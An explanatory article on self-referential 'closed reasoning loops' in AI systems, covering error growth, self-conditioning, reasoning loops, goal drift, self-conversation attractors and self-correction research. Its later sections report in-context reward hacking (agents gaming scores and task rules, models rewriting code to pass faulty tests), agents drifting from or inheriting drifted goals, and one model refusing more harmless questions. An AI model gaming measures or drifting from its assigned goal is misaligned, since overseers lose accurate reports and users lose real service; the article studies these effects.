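# Closed reasoning loops in AI systems: why self-referential reasoning without external checks is a safety concern

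## What a closed reasoning loop is and when its errors grow

A closed reasoning loop is a process in which an AI system's output becomes its next input, with no external check between rounds. One example is a chatbot that revises its own answer ten times without consulting anything else. Another is a system that repeatedly writes its own training examples and learns from them. Such loops matter for AI safety because a mistake in one round becomes part of the starting point for the next. Similarly, if a system's goal shifts slightly from what its developers intended, the next round may start from the shifted goal, and nothing inside the loop compares it with the original.

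"Closed reasoning loop" is not a standard technical term, and the relevant research is spread across several literatures that use other names. A close match appears in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which lists "closed loops without external grounding" among four structural differences between language models and human learners. People also learn by thinking alone, but they use knowledge they have already tested against perception and other people, and will test again. A language model can run for many rounds without such a test. The paper is theoretical and relies on other people's experiments.

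### Language models, agents and training

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

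A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next words. It includes the user's question, any instructions and documents, and everything the model has written so far in its answer. The model adds a word or part of a word, reads the longer text, and adds another. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, and it means that even in a one-paragraph answer, some of the model's output becomes its input.

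Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training models to do this has been one of the main recent sources of improvement, especially in mathematics and other fields where someone can verify each step.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to work towards a goal over many steps. It plans, acts, reads the result and plans again. Anthropic, an AI company, notes in its engineering guidance that an agent running in a loop keeps generating material that could be relevant to its next turn. Whether the agent is in a closed reasoning loop depends on where that material comes from. An error message from running a program gives the agent information from outside the model, while its own note that the program should work does not. Longer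 tasks also take more rounds, and researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score, called the reward, instead of worked examples. The model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic test, such as comparing the output with the known answer to an arithmetic problem. It can also come from a model, including the one being trained.

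### Five routes from output back to input

Output can return to an AI system in these ways:

- As context. The model reads what it wrote earlier, whether a moment ago in the same answer or last week in a file of notes.
- As reward. The model's own judgement of its output supplies the score that training then pushes upwards.
- As training data. Developers train a model on text that it, or an earlier model, produced.
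- As code. An agent edits the software it runs on, including the instructions and tools that shape its next step.
- As a successor. An AI system helps to build the next AI system, which helps to build the one after (recursive self-improvement).

The routes differ in how long a mistake lasts. Han and colleagues distinguish an error that spreads through later reasoning while the model is answering from one that further training embeds in the weights. Clearing the context removes the first kind, unless someone saved the error elsewhere. An error in the weights is present from the start of every later conversation until someone finds it and trains it out.

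### Open and closed loops in control theory

The terms "open" and "closed" come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes on target. A boiler on a timer is an open-loop system because it burns for a set hour however warm the house is. A thermostat is closed-loop because the temperature it measures determines what the heater does next. Engineers often prefer closed-loop systems because they can correct their own errors.

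In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Worley (2024) based a safety argument on this distinction. An open-loop AI system can carry out a plan but cannot change it in response to results. Someone has to improve the system for it to get better at its task, which gives them an opportunity to apply human judgement. A closed-loop system can observe how well its actions work and adjust by itself. In Worley's example, a closed-loop paperclip machine can detect that its output is lower than it could be and respond. Worley concluded that open-loop AI is less likely to threaten human existence, and proposed a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop.

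Worley concedes five problems with the proposal. No physical system is perfectly open, because its outputs affect the world its inputs come from. Two open-loop systems can form a closed one when joined. A system may also be open at one level and closed at another, like a language model whose weights never change but whose memory and context alter its behaviour. A closed-loop system could appear open until it was beyond control. People will also keep improving open-loop systems, which can make those systems dangerous too. The second and third problems most weaken the distinction as a rule for regulators, because they mean nobody can classify a system by inspecting only one of its parts.

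Jordan Reynolds, commenting under the post, objected to the definition. Reynolds argued that to close the loop, a system must not only feed its output back but also evaluate it against some objective and feed back that evaluation. By this definition, a chatbot that only rereads its own text is autoregressive but not closed-loop, because no judgement of success or failure steers its next step.

A loop that returns only text can carry an error forward, but it has no target to optimise for. If the loop also returns an evaluation, it can optimise, and it will do so for whatever the evaluation actually rewards. Neither kind of loop has an external check if the system supplies the evaluation itself.

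Feedback itself is not the hazard. Another comment under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how fast and how far such a controller may change a setting. Those controllers read sensors, whereas a closed reasoning loop is closed to outside information. What engineers call an open loop can therefore be a closed reasoning loop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, study language models that forecast a series of numbers by feeding each prediction into the next, and they call this "open-loop" because no measurement of the real outcome ever returns.

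### What counts as an external check

An external check is a test whose result does not depend on the system being tested and which can correct or stop that system.

A check most clearly lacks independence when a model reviews its own answer. Because the same weights produce the answer and the critique, the critique has the same errors and blind spots, as Han and colleagues argue. A calculator, a thermometer, or a person who works out the answer separately does not depend on the model in this way. Other checks are independent to varying degrees. A person who reads only the model's summary of its work depends on the model for the facts, and a second model may have learned the same mistakes from the same training text.

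The case for requiring power comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A monitoring program that records every step of an agent's work provides only sensing. If nobody reads the log, or the reader cannot halt the agent, the loop is incomplete and the agent carries on as before. The paper also requires capacity, which includes how often a controller can intervene. An inspector with full authority to stop a process does not control it if they arrive after the damage is done.

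Han and colleagues attribute the success of some self-improvement methods to an outside signal. In one method, called STaR, a model writes out reasoning for many problems and trains only on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a program it has written only after the program passes a check that draws on what happened in the game. Both systems learn largely from their own output, but information from outside the model helps determine which output they keep. Han and colleagues present the need for an outside signal as a theoretical claim to test, not as an established law.

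### Does a closed loop have to diverge?

Some writers make a much stronger claim, that any loop without an external check must drift without limit. Judan (2025), in *Loop-Breaking Architecture for AGI Safety*, a self-published white paper, states it as a theorem. Judan defines a closed thought-reasoning loop by the formula

T(n+1) = R(T(n))

where T(n) is the system's "thought state" at step n, R is a reasoning function inside the system, and no external constraint acts between one state and the next. The theorem is that every such system shows "unbounded emergence". The proof runs as follows. Each step can modify the reasoning function itself, which creates positive feedback, and with no outside constraint the state can drift arbitrarily far from where it began.

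The proof fails at the last step because it shows at most that the state *can* drift, while the theorem requires that it *must*. The rule "halve the number you have" is a counterexample. It satisfies the definition, since each output is the next input and nothing outside intervenes, but it approaches zero from any starting number. A system that can rewrite its own rule need not diverge either. If it multiplies its state by a number it chooses each round, it may choose smaller and smaller multipliers. Judan calls the proof an induction, but an induction has to show that each step passes a property on to the next, and no step here forces the distance to grow. Positive feedback can drive a system either to instability or to a new equilibrium, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on agents and cybernetics.

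A model with fixed weights that always chooses its most likely next word cannot drift without limit, even with no external check. Its context has a maximum length, so the number of different contexts is finite, though astronomically large. The process must eventually return to a context it has already had, and from then on it repeats itself forever. However, reaching that point could take longer than any practical run, and real systems usually add some randomness to the choice of words.

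An iterated process can settle, cycle or grow, and experiments on language models have found more than one of these behaviours. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran the same small model (8 billion weights) for 50 rounds under each of two instructions, starting from a sentence about the power of music. When told to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning, the model produced text that settled. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, successive versions scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. When the model was told to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2 and no stable region appeared. One sentence and two instructions are limited evidence, and the second instruction explicitly asked for a change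 in meaning, but the first result is enough to show that loops don't always diverge.

Closed loops can also fall into cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a range of models paraphrase their own paraphrases for 15 rounds. The wording began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance from the number of character edits separating the texts, with 1 for a perfect two-step cycle. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B, among the least regular, scored 0.60. Tacheny saw no such alternation in the fluency loop, possibly because that study compared meanings and two alternating paraphrases mean nearly the same thing. The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues rotated the task among four different models, which suggests that adding another model does not by itself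 add an outside influence. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study mainly of DeepSeek and Qwen models, reports something similar in chains of thought, where the reasoning can become circular in content before the wording visibly repeats.

A closed reasoning loop can settle on a wrong answer. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models criticise and revise their own answers ten times. Without outside evidence, the amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the early and later rounds, while accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed flat or slipped slightly. Some sequences had converged on a stable error. One outside verification at the third round raised the amount of change by 28%, though more rewriting does not necessarily mean more correct answers. This was a small independent study of models that are now old. Still, it suggests that people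 could mistake a wrong answer for a finished one because it has stopped changing, a risk that talk of runaway drift obscures.

### A worked example of error growth

Simple arithmetic shows what decides between settling and growing. Suppose a process begins with no error. Each round multiplies the error it inherits by a fixed number, a, and then adds one unit of new error:

error(n+1) = a × error(n) + 1

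This is an illustration, not a model of any real system, because reasoning errors do not come in units and no real process has a single constant a.

If a = 0.5, each round loses half of the inherited error. The sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settles at 2, the value at which the half lost exactly equals the one unit added. No one checks anything, and the error stays small. If a = 1.1, each round enlarges the inherited error by a tenth. The error reaches about 16 after ten rounds and continues upwards at an increasing rate. (A negative a, meaning that each round overcorrects, can give a cycle: with a = −1 the error alternates between 1 and 0.)

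Now add an external check to the growing case. Every five rounds, it removes 80% of whatever error has built up.

| Rounds completed | a = 0.5, no check | a = 1.1, no check | a = 1.1, just after a check every five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15.94 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 57.27 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1,163.91 | 1.80 |

The inspector's checks are infrequent and imperfect, but they still keep the error near 1.8 just after each visit. The error climbs to about 9 between visits, so anyone who relied on the output just before a visit would face five times as much error as just after one.

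The error stays bounded if a check comes at least every 16 rounds. Over k rounds, the inherited error grows by a factor of 1.1 to the power k, and the check then reduces it to one fifth. The product of these two factors is below 1 for any interval up to 16 rounds. At 17 rounds it exceeds 1, and the error grows without limit. Even with a check every 16 rounds, the error becomes large, eventually swinging between about 89 and about 444.

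The quality of the check also matters. If it shared some of the system's blind spots and so removed only 30% of the error, it would have to come at least every three rounds, and the five-round schedule that worked before would fail.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same recursion for language models that forecast from their own predictions, with a matrix in place of the single number a. Their formula gives an upper limit on the error. This limit grows geometrically when the multiplier exceeds 1, but they say that not every such forecaster diverges. They also conclude that making each step more accurate is not enough if the process still magnifies earlier errors. In the worked example, halving the error added each round cuts the ten-round total from about 16 to about 8 but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

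Zhang and colleagues correct every prediction before it becomes input. If the error were known exactly, this would lower the multiplier from a to a − 1, so 1.1 would become 0.1 and the error would settle at about 1.1. The true error isn't known during forecasting, so they train an additional component to estimate it from earlier forecasts. Any mistake in that estimate adds new error in every round, which raises the level at which the total error settles.

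## How a model's own text steers its later reasoning

A language model writing an ordinary answer is in a similar position to those forecasters. At every step it gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it picks a word, usually a likely one. Suppose "Tuesday" has a 55% chance and "Wednesday" 40%, and the software picks "Tuesday". The text doesn't record how close the choice was.

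Once a language model has written a word, it uses that word as evidence when predicting what comes next. Models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, where the earlier part is a good guide to the later part. A report that puts a meeting on Tuesday in its second line will usually still have it on Tuesday in its tenth. A model that has written "Tuesday" is therefore more likely to write other things that fit Tuesday, whether or not the day was right, though it may still go back and correct a mistake.

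### When each step fails independently

The simplest estimate of how errors add up leaves out the effect of a model's earlier text on its later steps. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. A model with 99% accuracy per step would then complete 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 90% of the time.

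Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693. Gains that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can handle. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy stays constant, but the same paper shows that the second assumption is wrong.

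### Planting mistakes in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is hard only because it is long. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, and it must look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models in the main comparison got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These models answered without a chain of thought.

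Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors did not cause this drop. The context might have become too long for the model to use well, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history,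 but they still became less accurate when the history contained errors. This may be because larger models are better at continuing a text in the way it has begun, and a text full of mistakes most plausibly continues with more of them.

Self-conditioning affects the error rate only after the first mistake, so it does not change the chance of a perfect run. To take invented numbers, suppose the error rate starts at 1% per step and each past mistake adds one percentage point. The expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is then 1.7 instead of 1, a small difference, but in 300 steps it is about 19 instead of 3. This is the recursion from the worked example above with a multiplier of 1.01. Removing an early mistake therefore also prevents some later ones.

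Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to think before answering, did not show self-conditioning in this experiment. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right more than continuing the text plausibly. The second is that the model's earlier thinking does not stay in the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh, and its written reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Some further tests on models without this training fit the second reason. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while telling the model to reason step by step did not eliminate it, and asking the model to verify its own answers only partly helped.

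Reasoning training may not have solved the problem in general. The result covers one family of models on a task where a model doesn't need its old answers, because it can recompute the total from the words in its context. But an agent halfway through repairing a program has to build on its earlier work. The paper does find self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, such as a simulated online shop.

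Feeding output back as input also helps models greatly. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without writing out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did over 100, and GPT-5 did 2,176.

### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

In long chains of thought, a model can repeat the same reasoning without making progress. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested openly available reasoning models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in it at least 20 times.

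Looping depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the model's most likely next word. At low temperature, every model tested looped. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion version in 37%. Looping also varied with problem difficulty. One small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

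OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on text written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause. They use a simple calculation to show how this could happen. Suppose the teacher makes the correct next move 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct move from four similar ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to an earlier point, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, so a student that always takes its most likely move will go back every time.

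In other cases the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. When counting the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, the model made an error, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated this cycle with the same error several times. It had detected that something was wrong, but the contradiction did not show which step to change.

Repetition then reinforces itself, because the model becomes more confident in continuing a phrase each time it repeats it. *Circular Reasoning* links this to attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the context influence the next word. Attention falls mostly on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent words, so once the recent words are repetitive, they make more repetition likely. The same study found that patterns in a model's internal activity can predict some loops before they appear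 in the text, which could let software interrupt them early.

Raising the temperature makes most loops disappear, and many developers recommend it. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap, because the student models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher and the errors in learning remained. Switching to a better model helped in one case they examined. When the teacher continued the text from just before the student's final loop, it made substantial progress even at temperature zero, so the text alone did not cause the loop. But switching models does not always help, as the paraphrasing cycles showed.

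### Goals that shift during long tasks

An agent usually receives its goal as a few sentences of instructions at the top of its context, followed by a growing record of its own actions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether agents keep to their instructions over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book. It defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instructions over time. All the agents evaluated drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to do something else. Further experiments suggested that agents became more prone to continue earlier patterns as the context grew. Self-conditioning involves the same tendency, except that the model continues a pattern in its sums rather than its actions.

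Newer agents resist goal drift better, but they can still drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a stock-trading simulation, where they ran a fictional hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. They mostly kept to the goal under direct pressure, but when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct course. An agent that resists outside pressure may therefore still follow a bad record that it treats as its own. This matters in practice because a developer might reasonably start a job with a cheap model and hand it to a better one when the job gets difficult.

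A perfectly steady agent would not be safe in every respect. Both papers point out that deceiving people over a long period also requires holding on to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* adds that this risk is limited for now because current agents cannot reliably hold on to one. Making agents steadier therefore helps only if they keep the goal their developers intended.

### Reward hacking without training

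An agent that can see a score can drift toward whatever raises it. For example, a customer-service agent might see how many complaints it has closed after each batch of replies and keep notes on what worked. Short replies declaring the matter resolved close more complaints, so the agent writes more of them and records another success in its notes. Nobody is measuring whether the customers' problems went away, so the count keeps rising while the service gets worse.

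Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, an idea that dates to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues. Ordinary reward hacking happens in training, where a score changes the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the model as adapting its outputs through its context and feedback loops. A developer could therefore test a model, find no sign of reward hacking, and still see it develop during a long enough task.

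In 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge* provided an early demonstration using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which began to game task rules after repeatedly reflecting on their previous attempts within a single context. Neither model had been trained on a series of tasks with exploitable loopholes, which is how earlier work had produced serious gaming, such as a model editing its own reward function.

*COBALT* (2026), a study of models that write code over several turns, tested a narrower case by giving models incorrect results from software tests. The models could change their program but not the tests, so a model that already had a correct program should have kept it. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests, and training on examples with deliberately wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This loop was not closed, because the tests came from outside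 the model, but the result shows that an independent check can push a system away from a right answer if the check itself is wrong.

Both experiments show that models game a measure when the context encourages it. The customer-service example is worrying because the unmeasured damage grows from round to round, but neither experiment shows how fast.

### Models in conversation with copies of themselves

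When two copies of a model talk to each other with no task and no human, almost everything in the conversation comes from the model's own tendencies. Anthropic reported such a test in the May 2025 system card (the safety and evaluation report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4. It analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each, which began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of interactions, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis) or blank messages.

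Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in. The system card gives the 90% figure only for the turn to consciousness and uses "most" for the spiritual ending, though the figure is sometimes cited as the share of conversations that ended in bliss. But Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, recalled in an interview for Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations had followed the whole path.

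In about 13% of automated safety tests, the bliss state also interrupted the model's assigned task or role within 50 turns. Some of those roles were harmful, and in one test the model went from planning a covert criminal network to writing short verses about emptiness. But when two copies of the model could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual appeared. The bliss state may therefore result largely from making a model continue after it has run out of things to say.

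### Why do these conversations converge?

The system card says only that the state emerged without intentional training for it. The best-known explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, he compares it to asking an image generator to copy its own picture repeatedly until the result is a caricature. As Ko and Geiping (2026) summarise the argument in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, each copy of the model reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and over many turns a small bias takes over the conversation. They also mention a second explanation, that training defines the "assistant" character only loosely, so with no human to respond to, the character falls back on whatever training reinforced most. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has decisive evidence.

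Ko and Geiping studied convergence more broadly by having copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and tracked how these changed. Conversations began in a common region and then moved apart, with each model's moving toward its own area whatever the topic. The separation score they report is weak evidence for this, because its formula gives a value above 1 even when two models' endings overlap completely. Their repeat runs are more persuasive, because conversations with different random choices ended in similar places and the pattern held when the researchers removed the instruction to argue for or against.

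They also paired different models. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Adding a second model may therefore just replace one model's habits with another's.

### Do newer models still converge?

Conversations between copies of later models still converge, though often on something other than bliss. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a repeat of the test on several models, with 200 conversations for each. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emojis. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of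 why the two copies could not finish. In one, a copy promised to let the other's symbol be the last word, but the exchange continued. Anthropic also observed that models sometimes invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns.

A more recent test gave a different result for the 4.5 generation. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ because the two tests used different prompts or definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count a final phase of "symbolic compression" as bliss, which could include endings that Anthropic classifies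 as emoji exchanges. The newest Claude models may behave differently again, but Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no self-conversation test in its contents.

Three of the seven models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied did not enter the attractor, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself more than any particular model. The changes between Claude generations also suggest that training strongly influences where a conversation ends, even when nobody is aiming for a particular ending.

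None of this shows a model talking itself into a harmful goal. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested for a related effect by placing each finished conversation in the model's context and then asking it dangerous scientific questions. Models that had previously given some unsafe answers gave fewer, and the improvement was larger after conversations that had reached bliss. The researchers are cautious about the cause because the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and a conversation about arithmetic also reduced unsafe answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless questions as before. The test covered only how models answer questions, and an agent with tools and a task might be affected in other ways by a long conversation with itself.

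## How well models check their own answers

The easiest way to check a model's work is to ask the same model to review it. In the standard procedure, called self-correction, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. It can repeat the last two steps any number of times. Self-correction is a closed reasoning loop unless the model receives outside feedback, such as a test result, between rounds.

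If a model can recognise that its answer is wrong, why did it give that answer?

### Early experiments

Early experiments on self-correction reported gains of about 7 percentage points on school maths problems and 15 on common-sense questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that these gains had depended on the answer key. The earlier experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. Someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice test would also improve under these rules.

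Huang and colleagues then took away the answer key and ran two rounds of self-correction. Accuracy fell for all four models on both tasks:

| Model | School maths, before | School maths, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

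The smallest drops mean little, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per task, so one percentage point is two questions. The large drops are more informative. Wrong options on the common-sense test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request for a review pushed GPT-3.5 to switch to another option. Other wordings of the request did not improve the results either.

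Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from unfair comparisons. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated a maths problem, producing nine answers in total, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. An earlier study of a writing task with required content had put more informative instructions in the request for feedback than in the original question. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original question, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

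Self-correction requires a model both to find a mistake and to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding the mistakes, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 53% of the time. The mistakes were not subtle, since people with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were.

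Fixing mistakes was easier than finding them. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from that point. On a task that required tracking objects as people swapped them, it corrected 44% of its wrong answers and changed 7% of its right answers (three out of 45) to wrong ones. When they gave it a random location instead, it corrected only 20% of its wrong answers.

### Why more rounds may not help

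Whether a round of self-correction helps depends on how many right answers it spoils as well as how many wrong ones it repairs. Let f be the share of right answers that each round spoils, and g the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If accuracy before the round is A, accuracy afterwards is

A(next) = (1 − f) × A + g × (1 − A)

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the round repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the two kinds of change cancel out, which happens when f × A = g × (1 − A). Solving for A gives the limit:

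A = g / (f + g)

Each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and this limit by 1 − f − g. If f and g are both between 0 and 1, that multiplier is between −1 and 1, so accuracy approaches the limit from any starting point. This is the recursion from the worked example of error growth, with the share of wrong answers as the error. That share can't grow past 100%, but it can settle at a high level.

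Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, got 900 right, and now reviews its answers in repeated rounds. In each round, it changes a fraction f of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a fraction g of its wrong answers. If f = 0.10 and g = 0.20, the model spoils 90 right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones in the first round, so accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. Accuracy falls to 78% after the second round and approaches 67% with further rounds. It falls even though the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because the model starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. If f = 0.01 and g = 0.72, the model spoils 9 answers and corrects 72 in the first round, so accuracy rises to 96%, and it approaches 99% with further rounds.

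If a round of revision corrects a share g of the model's wrong answers and makes a share f of its right answers wrong, it raises accuracy only when current accuracy is below g / (f + g). At 90% accuracy, g has to be more than nine times f, and at 99%, more than 99 times f. The object-tracking figures from Tyen and colleagues give a break-even point of about 87%. They calculate that the same procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, even though the model is given the location of each mistake.

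The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are deeper. If so, a stronger model needs a very low f to benefit from self-correction.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same limit in different notation and tested it over five rounds on eight models. Using f and g estimated from one round, they predicted accuracy curves that closely matched the measured ones. They also set the initial accuracy of a small Llama 3 model to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they gave the model a perfect verifier that protected every right answer (f = 0), accuracy approached 100%.

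The formula assumes that f and g stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found this to be nearly true for the Llama 3 model, but it may not be true elsewhere. In the second example above, the 72% of errors that the model repairs in the first round might be the easy ones. If it could never repair the rest, accuracy would stay near 96% instead of reaching 99%. Yang and colleagues also gave the model only its latest answer in each round, and a model given all its earlier attempts may behave differently.

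### Where self-correction now helps

More recent models can gain from self-correction, especially on problems whose answers they can easily check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of self-correction with five models on several kinds of task. The largest improvement was on satisfiability problems, where self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors. In these problems, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the list.

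Stav and colleagues report how many answers each model changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, from which one can calculate f, g and the limit. The table shows some of their results. The other two tests are BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | Before | After one round | f | g | Limit if rates stayed constant |
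|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.5% | 68% | 99% |
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 65.0% | 6% | 50% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (open answers) | 35.3% | 47.0% | 7% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% | 34% |

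The limits are extrapolated from a single round, but the differences in f are large. The models almost never abandoned a right answer on satisfiability problems, while they abandoned a quarter or more of their right answers on the multiple-choice questions in the last two rows. Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, self-correction also tended to help more on tasks that other language models had rated as easier to verify.

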